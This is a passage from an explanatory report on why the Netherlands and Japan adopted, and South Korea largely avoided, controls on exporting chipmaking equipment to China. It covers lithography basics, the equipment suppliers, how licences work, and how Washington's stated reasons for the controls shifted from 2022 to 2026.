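# Why the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined or resisted controls on chipmaking equipment for China

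## Chipmaking machines, export licences and the countries that supply them

Export controls on chipmaking equipment require companies to get their government's permission before selling abroad the machines that make computer chips. Governments have restricted exports of some of these machines since the Cold War. The present dispute began on 7 October 2022, when the United States restricted the sale to China of advanced chips for artificial intelligence and of the machines that could make them. American firms do not build every machine a chip factory needs, so the US government asked the other supplier countries to adopt similar controls. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own in 2023, citing military use. South Korea, whose two largest chipmakers run big factories in China, largely refrained.

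### How the machines make a chip

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on a polished disc of silicon called a wafer. An advanced chip has dozens of layers, and most of them are made with the same few kinds of machine.

Lithography prints the circuit pattern on the wafer. A machine called a track coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film, the resist. A scanner then projects a reduced image of a mask's pattern onto the film, and the track washes away the parts that the light has made soluble. Etching machines use a reactive gas or liquid to carve trenches and holes in the areas the resist leaves bare. Deposition machines add thin films of metal or insulator, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. Other machines clean the wafer and polish it flat. Inspection and measurement tools detect defects and check that each layer lines up with the one below, because an unnoticed error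 in one layer wastes all the work that follows.

How fine a pattern a scanner can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens. Engineers write the limit as

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

where the half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, NA is the numerical aperture (a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus), and k₁ is a factor for the rest of the process that cannot fall below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light of 193 nanometres. In the immersion version a film of water between lens and wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35, which puts the limit at about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres, and even with a numerical aperture of only 0.33 their limit is about 10.

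Fabs get below the immersion limit by patterning the same layer in several steps. The simplest method splits a dense pattern between two masks, each carrying every second line. The fab prints and etches the first set of lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the second set in the gaps. Another method prints the lines once, deposits a film on their side walls and then strips out the original lines, leaving two thin walls in place of each line. Either method roughly halves the spacing, and a fab can repeat it. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made its first "7-nanometre" chips this way in 2018, without EUV. The number is the name of a product generation, not a measurement.

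Making fine chips without EUV takes longer and creates more waste, because every extra pass needs more deposition, etching and inspection and brings another chance of misalignment. Triolo (2023), in *South Korea*, judged EUV a much more efficient way to make finer chips and said it becomes necessary at roughly 7 nanometres. A country without EUV therefore needs more etching and deposition machines per chip, so the firms that sell those machines matter to the controls almost as much as the maker of the scanners.

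### Who makes them

Five companies hold an estimated 80 to 85% of the chipmaking equipment market, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 investigation by the US House Select Committee on the CCP. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Smaller Korean suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML; Nikon and Canon (Japan) | none of note |
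| Coating and developing resist | Tokyo Electron | SEMES |
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | SEMES |
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International (Netherlands) | Wonik IPS, Jusung Engineering |
| Cleaning | Screen (Japan), Tokyo Electron, Lam Research | SEMES |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech (Japan) | Nextin |

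ASML has about 83% of the lithography market, by the committee's figures, and is the only company that sells EUV machines. Nikon also makes immersion DUV scanners, while Canon sells older and simpler machines. In 2025 ASML took in $27.5 billion of a world equipment market of $136.2 billion, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. ASML depends on the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT, its only source of lenses and mirrors, to build its scanners.

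South Korea matters more as a buyer of chipmaking machines than as a supplier. Samsung and SK Hynix are among the world's largest buyers, while the country's own toolmakers, such as Samsung's subsidiary SEMES, are small compared with the big five. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* puts the United States' share of the value added in chipmaking equipment in 2024 at 41%, and Europe's and Japan's at 24% each, leaving 11% for all other countries, including South Korea and China.

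China still depends on imported chipmaking tools. It spent $38 billion with the five big toolmakers in 2024, 39% of their combined revenue, according to the US House Select Committee. Chinese firms have gained ground in polishing, etching and deposition, but CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that lithography remained a critical constraint.

### How an export licence works

An exporter first checks its product against a published list that describes machines by technical features, such as the wavelength of a scanner. If the product matches an entry, the company applies for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use. The licensing authority is the Bureau of Industry and Security in the United States, the foreign ministry in the Netherlands and the trade ministry in Japan and South Korea. It can approve the application, refuse it or attach conditions.

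Two countries that control the same machine can treat the same order differently because their licensing policies differ. American officials generally begin from a presumption of denial when a company asks to sell controlled chips to China, so the licence requirement is in practice a ban. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Japan reportedly did not adopt that presumption for its equipment rules.

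A list control attaches to the item, whoever the buyer is. An end-use control attaches to what the buyer may do with it, and so can catch goods on no special list. Take an ordinary cleaning machine from an American factory. Under the rule of October 2022 it needed a licence if the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that a Chinese fab would use it to make advanced chips, which the rule defined as:

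- logic chips of 16 nanometres or below
- working memory (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or below
- storage memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more

The same machine could go to a Chinese fab making simple chips for cars without tripping that control.

Washington also restricts services, as well as sales to buyers named on its Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required American citizens and companies to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even where the goods involved are foreign. The service restrictions matter because the machines need constant maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (2026) describes ASML and Tokyo Electron keeping full-time staff at Chinese fabs to calibrate tools and swap parts, work that American toolmakers are no longer allowed to do at the advanced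 plants.

Allied governments have narrower powers than the United States. CSIS says they can all put chipmaking machines on a national control list, and the Netherlands and Japan did so in 2023 under existing laws. But their end-use controls, with a possible exception for the European Union, cover only weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. Their controls on services have the same limits. The United States has argued that helping to make advanced chips in China could amount to support for weapons of mass destruction, but its allies do not define such support that broadly.

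### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Most entries on allied export control lists come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary 1996 agreement through which 42 states coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses). It replaced CoCom, the Western committee that had restricted trade with the Soviet bloc.

The Wassenaar Arrangement was poorly suited to the controls Washington wanted in 2022, because adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia. Members normally agree on additions once a year, and CSIS estimates that the whole process can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances. The founding document also states that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states", which is hard to reconcile with a policy about China. Governments that wanted new controls therefore began to agree on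 them in smaller groups and enact them nationally, an informal practice known as "Wassenaar minus one". The United States has since reduced its engagement with the arrangement. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar and cut back their contacts with foreign governments.

Each member decides its own licences, even for items on the common list. EUV scanners had been on the list for years when, around 2018, the Dutch government apparently refused to let ASML ship one to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Triolo writes that the government never made the decision public, and that American officials had reportedly shared classified information to bring about the refusal.

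### How American rules reach foreign machines

Firms can avoid a national export control by moving production to another country. In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. Japan had no rule that applied to its technology abroad.

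The United States does. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule it claims authority over goods made in other countries with American technology or software. Washington first used the rule on a large scale against the Chinese company Huawei, and in October 2022 extended it to advanced chips and supercomputers bound for China. The version for chipmaking equipment came in December 2024, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A foreign machine of a listed type, bound for China, falls under it in any of these cases:

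- The machine is itself the direct product of specified American technology or software.
- The plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product.
- The machine contains a part that came from such a plant.

The last and broadest case can cover even an etching machine built outside the United States with no American parts. The machine contains control chips, and nearly every fab in the world uses American tools somewhere on its production line. The bureau therefore presumes that any chip was made using at least one American tool, and it treats a single chip inside a listed machine as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

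On that reading, American law could cover almost every advanced chipmaking machine, but the United States chose not to assert its claim over every country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742* exempts exporters in 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea, from the main equipment requirements. A country that adopts equivalent controls can also win an exemption for the machines concerned. The Dutch and Japanese governments thus kept control of their own licensing decisions because the United States held back, though the MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would put a deadline on that restraint.

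### Stated reason, motive and cause

A government that adopts or refuses a control usually gives a stated reason in a law, a letter or a speech. Its motive is what the people who decided wanted to bring about. The cause is the factor without which the decision would have gone the other way or come at another time. A stated reason can be sincere without being the cause. For example, a minister may fear that a machine will help a foreign army, but sign the order only because an ally pressed for it that year.

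In 2019 Japan imposed controls on chemical exports to South Korea, citing lapses in South Korea's handling of sensitive goods and a loss of trust between the two governments. South Korea saw the controls as retaliation for 2018 rulings by its courts that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers. Japan denied this. On 6 March 2023 South Korea announced that a Korean foundation would pay the victims, and ten days later Japan agreed to lift the controls. This timing is the best evidence about the cause. It strongly suggests that the dispute over the rulings drove the policy, though it cannot prove that Japan invented its complaints about export handling.

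Documents are enough to establish the reason a government gave for its decision, but its motive and the cause of the decision have to be inferred from the timing, what the government did once circumstances changed, and the choices of other governments that came under similar pressure and acted differently.

### Chronology, October 2022 to December 2026

- **7 October 2022:** The United States restricts exports to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them.
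- **January 2023:** The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reach an unpublished agreement in principle on equipment.
- **March 2023:** The Dutch and Japanese governments announce that they will introduce controls.
- **July 2023:** Japan's licence requirement for 23 types of equipment takes effect.
- **September 2023:** The Dutch licence requirement takes effect.
- **October 2023:** Washington tightens its chip and equipment rules, and widens the validated end user status that lets Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China receive American tools without separate licences.
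- **September 2024:** The Netherlands extends its licence requirement to older ASML immersion DUV models.
- **2 December 2024:** Washington extends the Foreign Direct Product Rule to chipmaking equipment and adds 140 companies to the Entity List.
- **April 2025:** New Dutch controls on measuring and inspection equipment take effect.
- **August 2025:** Washington announces that it will end the Korean factories' validated end user status on 31 December.
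- **April 2026:** Members of both houses of Congress introduce the MATCH Act.
- **July 2026:** Lawmakers move to put the MATCH Act and two other export control bills into the annual defence bill, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).
- **26 November 2026:** The Dutch trade minister tells parliament that the government opposes the MATCH Act, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).
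- **3 December 2026:** The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backs adding a set of China chip bills to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

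## The reasons Washington gave and how they changed

American officials have given four main reasons for the controls: China's military use of advanced chips, the size of the American lead in chip technology, leadership in AI and, when deciding whether to allow sales of Nvidia's chips to China, revenue and bargaining. An official can hold several of these at once, but each reason alone would lead to a different rule.

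| Reason | Machines to control | Treatment of licence applications | When the controls could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Those that make chips useful for weapons and military computing | Case by case, with refusal where the army may benefit | When the military risk passes |
| Largest possible lead | Any that would move Chinese chipmaking forward | Refusal, whoever the buyer | No natural end |
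| AI leadership | Those that make AI chips, and their parts | Refusal for AI chipmaking, leniency elsewhere | When one side has won, though nobody has defined winning |
| Revenue and bargaining | Any that China wants badly enough to pay for | Open to negotiation | When the price is right |

An ally that accepts one of these reasons has not thereby accepted the controls that follow from another.

### Military use

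For years before the controls on machines, the US government used the military argument to justify putting individual Chinese buyers on the Entity List. In 2015, for example, it listed four organisations involved with supercomputers that it believed were used for nuclear weapons work. In its rule of 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security applied the argument to China as a whole.

The bureau reasoned that China's armed forces use supercomputers and AI systems built with advanced chips to plan and decide faster, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to do calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited human rights abuses, chiefly AI surveillance. A ban on selling advanced chips to China would achieve little if China could make them at home, so the bureau also restricted the machines used to make them.

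The bureau's reason for not simply refusing sales to military buyers was "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing the barriers between its civilian and defence industries. Older American controls on services applied only when the provider knew of a forbidden use, and military-civil fusion made such uses harder to spot. The new rule therefore applies to fabs based on what they can make, whether or not anyone can show that their chips reach the army, and licence applications face a presumption of denial.

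The bureau made an exception for plants in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, including South Korea. It judges those applications case by case, weighing the level of technology, the plant's customers and its compliance plans. The exception fits a military rationale well, since a Korean memory maker has little reason to supply the Chinese army.

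The military reason explains the rule's technical thresholds less well. To show the danger, the bureau named two Chinese supercomputers, TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, that it believed were used for nuclear weapons work. They date from 2010 and 2013, before 16-nanometre chips were on sale, so China was already doing this work with logic chips coarser than the rule's limit. The bureau argued that finer chips compute faster and more efficiently, which helps in modelling nuclear explosions and missile flight. That is true of every improvement in chips, so it gives no particular reason to set the limit at 16 nanometres.

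The rule has no expiry date, but the bureau said it would replace its controls with those of a multilateral regime if one adopted controls on the same items.

### The largest possible lead

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave a reason that did not depend on who the buyer was. He said in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022) that the United States had until then followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

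As a simplified example of the change, suppose the best fabs in the world make 3-nanometre chips. Under a sliding scale, China cannot buy machines for the two newest generations, 3 and 5, but can buy machines for 7. Once the best fabs reach 2 nanometres, China can buy machines for 5, so it keeps advancing but stays two generations behind. If the limit instead stays fixed at 7, the gap widens with each new generation.

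The October 2022 rule sets fixed limits, and its 16-nanometre limit for logic chips was already well behind the best fabs. A sliding scale would not justify fixed limits, because it would move them as the technology advanced, so in this respect the rule closely follows Sullivan's speech. A military reason could also justify fixed limits.

Sullivan's reasons went beyond defence. He called computing, biotechnology and clean energy "force multipliers" for technology as a whole, and said that computing drives economic growth as well as military modernisation. He also said that sanctions had forced the Russians to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, which he took as evidence that export controls can hurt an adversary and in time weaken its forces. But the Russian case shows too that an army can fight with chips far simpler than those the October rule was meant to stop.

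### Where the two reasons part

If a Chinese plant that makes guidance chips for missiles ordered a twenty-year-old etching machine, an official worried about military use would refuse the sale regardless of the machine's age. An official who wanted the largest possible lead over China would have little reason to object, because the machine would not give Chinese industry any new capability.

Suppose a Chinese maker of phone chips with no known defence customers wants to buy an immersion scanner. An official concerned only with military use would investigate the buyer, perhaps attach conditions, and might approve the sale. An official trying to preserve a technological lead over China would refuse, because the engineers who learn to run the scanner will bring China closer to the frontier regardless of who buys the phones.

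The last order is for spare parts for a Korean-owned memory plant. The military risk is small, so the first official approves it. The second has to consider whether Chinese engineers and suppliers will learn something at the plant that they can take to a Chinese competitor.

A policy of keeping the lead at all costs is stricter than a military one towards a phone company but laxer towards a missile plant. Military-civil fusion brings the two policies together, because if any civilian fab may end up supplying the army, an official whose concern is military will also refuse it a scanner. Much of the military case for broad machine controls therefore rests on the claim that China's civilian fabs may supply its army. The bureau supported this claim with examples of Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, but gave no estimate of how much of civilian fabs' output reaches the armed forces.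 A government that doubts the claim can share Washington's military concern and still prefer to license case by case.

### Leadership in AI

In its October 2022 rule, the bureau noted Beijing's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, but mainly as part of its case about military modernisation and surveillance. Under President Trump, leadership in AI became a goal in its own right. An executive order of January 2025 called for the United States to keep its dominance in AI and ordered a plan for doing so. The White House issued the plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), on 23 July. It opens by declaring "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". According to its introduction, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

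The export control recommendations in the plan's last part, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full, include new controls on the sub-systems of chipmaking machines. The United States and its allies already restrict the major machines but leave many components uncontrolled, so a Chinese toolmaker can buy foreign components and build its own machine around them.

In the plan, the White House also wanted allies to adopt American controls and not to "backfill", that is, not to sell China what American firms may no longer sell. It proposed using the Foreign Direct Product Rule and secondary tariffs, which penalise a country for its dealings with a third one, against allies that backfilled. It preferred agreements among small groups of states to relying on treaty bodies alone.

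The goal of AI leadership justifies controlling fewer types of machines than Sullivan's goal of a lead does, at least in principle. It justifies controls on the equipment for making AI processors and the fast memory they need, but gives little reason to worry about a fab that makes simple chips for washing machines. How strict the controls should be depends on what leadership means. If it means having more computing power than China, the United States should sell China neither the chips nor the machines. If it means that the world builds on American technology, some chip sales to China can help, because programmers who work on Nvidia's chips write software for them and find it harder to switch to a Chinese supplier.

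The plan offers American chips and models to countries "willing to join America's AI alliance" and recommends denying advanced computing power to foreign adversaries. But in the same month, the administration told Nvidia it could resume selling one of its AI chips to China.

### How far official texts speak of AGI

A government can want to lead in AI without believing in an AGI race. People who believe in such a race think the first state to build AI that matches people at nearly all mental work will gain something the second will not. Leadership in AI can mean much less, such as a larger market share or better models than a competitor has this year.

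The Action Plan mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. It comes closest in stating that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and in calling for the country to stay ahead in future breakthroughs. The White House compares the contest to the space race, which suggests a finish line, but never says where that line is. Sullivan's speech and the bureau's explanation of the October 2022 rule do not mention AGI either.

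The most explicit call for an AGI race from an official body came from outside export policy. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. The proposal concerned funding and contracts and included no request for allies to stop sales.

Two years later the word superintelligence did appear in an official text on export controls. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security press release of 15 November, announced restrictions on remote access to "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". It did not define the term, and it called the United States the global leader in "super intelligence technology", as though the technology already existed. The rule also covers the same family of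 chips that earlier rules called advanced computing chips, so "SI" looks like a new name for AI. The bureau did not claim that either country was about to build a machine more capable than people, or that the first to do so would win.

In Congress, John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, used the older language. He welcomed the Commerce Department's rule as protecting "America's lead in the AI race" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

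### Revenue and bargaining

Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within the American limits for China. The Trump administration stopped sales of the chip to China in April 2025 but allowed them again in July, Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from the Chinese sales. In December he agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 and raised the government's share to 25%.

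Politicians cited money and magnets in public remarks, but neither affects what a chip can do in a weapon. A control that rests on those reasons lasts only until someone offers enough to have it removed. The bureau defended its regulations differently. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) reports the bureau's statement that a January 2026 rule set additional national security requirements for H200 sales. Applicants that met them would get case-by-case consideration instead of a presumption of denial.

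A report from the House Foreign Affairs Committee shows how the bureau used this discretion. By 11 May 2026, as Huamani and Rugaber describe, it had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties. That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked for. The approvals included:

- 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries
- 75,000 for Alibaba
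- 43,000 for Baidu
- 4,000 for the carmaker BYD

The Pentagon has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military. In 2022 the bureau argued that such ties between civilian companies and the army made ordinary licensing unsafe. These licences are hard to reconcile with that argument, even though the H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip and Nvidia says the approvals came with strict conditions.

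The approvals also appear to have met resistance inside the government. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the bureau, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that Kessler sometimes did so over the objections of other agencies.

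Few H200 chips seem to have reached China. Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing also held them back by requiring its own import licences, and it approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent only in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it still held approvals. So the H200 decision is better evidence of how Washington ranked its reasons than of any large gain in Chinese computing power.

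The November 2026 rule, by contrast, tightened controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, and the new rule requires a licence to supply any data centre that provides them with "significant" computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. The bureau had approved the sale of a hundred times as many to Alibaba alone. The rule stops short of a ban, and the H200 needed a licence too, but the two decisions reflect very different levels of concern about the same kind of customer.

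The decisions may have differed partly because different departments made them. The Commerce Department approved the H200 sales. Its Bureau of Industry and Security said the November rule was the work of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticised Commerce for delaying restrictions on one of the companies renting out chips. But on 20 November he said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions. Commercial and security reasons were now competing within the administration.

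### The rules on machines stood still

While Washington negotiated over chips, it made no substantive update to its rules on chipmaking equipment between December 2024 and mid-2026. The decision to end the Korean plants' validated end user status changed which factories needed licences but not which machines the rules covered. The Action Plan's proposal to control sub-systems did not become a rule in that period.

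The November 2026 rule did not break the pattern. Besides the limits on remote access, the main changes that Morrison Foerster list are these:

- Exporters need licences to send advanced chips to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, because of the risk of diversion.
- Fabs and packaging firms have fewer ways to show that a chip made for an outside designer falls outside the controls.
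- The bureau formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips from January 2025 that the Trump administration had refused to enforce.

None of these adds a chipmaking machine to the control list. The push for wider machine controls had moved to Congress and the MATCH Act.

The military reason Washington gave in October 2022 covered chips and machines alike, so it cannot explain why a company with military ties may receive 75,000 advanced chips but not a machine for making such chips. Washington could defend selling chips while withholding machines by combining a commercial argument with Sullivan's argument about the lead. A chip provides a fixed amount of computing power and is outdated within a few years, whereas a machine can make chips for a decade or more. A government that wanted revenue now and a dependent customer later would therefore sell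 the chips and withhold the machines.

It is less clear that Washington chose this combination on purpose, because officials may have paused the machine rules for so long only to avoid upsetting their trade talks with Beijing.

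## Military use as the reason given by the Netherlands and Japan

When the Dutch and Japanese governments announced their controls in March 2023, both gave military use as the main reason. This reason committed an ally to less than any other Washington had offered by then, because a government could adopt it without mentioning China or taking a position on how far ahead of China the United States should be.

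### The Dutch letters and the order

The Dutch cabinet adopted a special framework for exports of chip technology on 18 December 2020, almost two years before the American rule of October 2022, and informed parliament in confidence. Liesje Schreinemacher, then minister for foreign trade, described it openly on 1 December 2022 in a letter to the lower house, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022). Chips go into phones, refrigerators and military equipment alike, she wrote, which makes them inherently dual use, and the ordinary test for dual-use exports did not do justice to that. The framework therefore has three aims of its own:

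- to keep Dutch goods from contributing to unwanted end use, such as military deployment or weapons of mass destruction
- to prevent unwanted strategic dependence
- to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards

Only the aim about end use is military, but officials weigh each application against all three.

Schreinemacher announced the new controls on 8 March 2023 in another letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023). She repeated the aims and said she was acting now because the government's own analysis of the technology and talks with "international partners" had both shown that further controls were necessary. She did not name the partners. The only foreign state she named was Russia, which she mentioned because it could block a multilateral control as a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

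The order itself appeared on 30 June in the government gazette, as the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and took effect on 1 September. It forbids anyone to export the following from the Netherlands without the minister's licence:

- scanners that can print details of 45 nanometres or less and align patterns to within 1.50 nanometres
- three kinds of deposition machine for advanced transistors and their wiring
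- pellicles, the thin films that keep dust off EUV masks, and the machines that make them
- software and technology for all of these

The 45-nanometre limit separates immersion scanners from earlier dry DUV scanners. Using the resolution formula with k₁ at 0.25, as the order does, the best immersion scanners come out at about 36 nanometres, below the limit, and a good dry scanner with a numerical aperture of about 0.93 comes out at about 52, above it. The alignment limit separates newer immersion scanners from older ones. Printing a layer in several passes depends on close alignment, so an older scanner is less useful for advanced chips even if its lens is just as good.

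In a memorandum attached to the order, Schreinemacher wrote that the machines make chips with an advanced architecture. These chips can contribute crucially to "certain advanced military applications" and can be used to develop advanced weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction. She argued that uncontrolled exports therefore endanger public security, and that the government needs to check beforehand who will use a machine and for what. She added that uncontrolled exports could have other significant consequences for the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies, but did not describe them. These consequences probably relate to the framework's aims on dependence and leadership.

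The memorandum gives no example of a weapon, an army or a case of diversion, whereas the American bureau had named two supercomputers. Schreinemacher may have had better evidence in private, since her letter of December 2022 came with a confidential annex, but the public argument relies on a series of things that might happen.

### The Japanese announcement

Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said on 14 February 2023 that Japan had to apply strict export controls to maintain international peace and security, according to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). At the time, he was still denying that his government had decided anything, although newspapers had reported an agreement with Washington and The Hague two weeks earlier.

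On 31 March 2023, Minister Nishimura announced that Japan would add 23 types of chipmaking machine to its control list. In *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), published by METI, he argued that advanced chips converted to military use could threaten international peace and security. The additions were meant to prevent such conversion and to fill a gap in the Wassenaar Arrangement. The ministry had also considered other countries' latest controls.

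A journalist asked whether he had China in mind, as the Americans did. Nishimura replied that the measure covered exports to all regions and that he had no particular country in mind. He said he had exchanged opinions with the United States and the Netherlands, but that Japan was not following the American rule, which was different in content. Another journalist pointed out that China bought about 30% of Japan's exports of these machines, and that these sales would now need individual licences. Nishimura answered that the same was true of exports to some 160 countries. He said the measure was a control, not a ban, and that where officials found no risk of conversion to military use, "exports will be permitted as usual".

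METI issued the final text on 23 May, along with a summary, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023). The text took effect on 23 July. It covers 23 types of equipment: 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three each for etching and cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The list covers more production steps than the Dutch one, as expected given that Japanese firms build machines for nearly every step.

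Nishimura had described the measure as Japan's own, which puzzled some of the people who had to apply it. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on export control, welcomed the list in its public comment, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見* (2023). It argued that a list was clearer and less burdensome than the American end-use controls, and that METI had kept to something like choke points. But in 2021 a METI advisory committee had recommended that small groups of states that hold a technology should control it together. CISTEC saw the new measure as a step in that direction and asked METI to make this clear.

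### Rules that name no country

| | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Machines controlled | Newer immersion scanners, three kinds of deposition machine, pellicle equipment | 23 types across six production steps |
| Licence needed for | All destinations outside the EU | All destinations, with bulk licences for 42 countries and regions |
| China named | No | No, and the minister denied having any country in mind |
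| Coordination with Washington | Talks with "international partners" | Talks with the United States and the Netherlands, but no "following suit" |
| Harm to prevent | Advanced weapons, weapons of mass destruction and unspecified long-term harm | Conversion to military use |

A country-neutral rule applies to a machine wherever it is going, but officials can still distinguish between destinations when they decide on licences. A Dutch exporter needs a licence to send a listed scanner to Taiwan, just as it does to China. Members of parliament asked Schreinemacher why her March letter had not mentioned China. Schreinemacher (2023) replied on 11 April that Dutch export control policy was country-neutral, and in the same answer listed the country of destination among the things officials consider.

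Japan sorts destinations earlier, by the type of licence an exporter needs. According to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023), exporters can use a bulk licence, which covers repeated shipments, for 42 favoured countries and regions, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Each export to China needs a separate permit. The headline describes the measure as drawn up with exports to China in mind.

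Despite their neutral wording, the controls were widely understood to be aimed at China. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023) of 21 April, Schreinemacher answered a committee's questions about a Chinese warning to her government and again called the measures country-neutral, but parliament filed the letter under "China". Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called Japan's controls an abuse and a departure from international trade rules, and demanded that Japan drop them.

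Leaving China's name out of the orders spares a government from publicly accusing a large customer, and it makes a complaint of discrimination somewhat harder to bring. It also helps with enforcement, because a licence requirement for China alone would invite dealers to buy a scanner for another country and send it on to China. Dutch members of parliament had asked about this route. The omission is therefore good evidence that the governments preferred not to argue about China in public, but not that they were hiding their motives.

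### How the reason fared as the lists grew

The Netherlands widened its controls on 7 September 2024. The Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) added immersion scanners that align patterns to between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres. The government expected nine licence applications initially and five a year after that. Reinette Klever, the new trade minister, wrote that these scanners too could be relevant to making chips for advanced military applications. She did not explain what had changed since June 2023, when her predecessor, who called the list of controlled equipment surgically precise, had left them off it. One possible reason is the phone that Huawei began selling in August 2023, whose 7-nanometre processor SMIC had made without EUV. The phone was evidence of what Chinese fabs could make, but it did not show how the Chinese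 army was using their chips.

The next extension took effect on 1 April 2025. It covered machines for inspection, measurement, cleaning and more kinds of deposition, as well as software for designing lithography masks. Klever's explanation in the Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025) reused much of the 2023 memorandum but changed the end of its key sentence, on what the chips could be used for. She replaced the development of advanced weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction with "unwanted (military) end use". The brackets around "military" leave room for unwanted non-military uses.

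Japan's second round of controls took effect on 28 May 2025. METI again said it wanted to prevent military diversion, this time of "important and emerging technologies", and that it was acting in international coordination and as a responsible holder of technology. Its guide to the changes, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025), lists new controls on machines for nearly every step of chipmaking and on advanced processors of the sort used for AI, but does not give AI as a reason.

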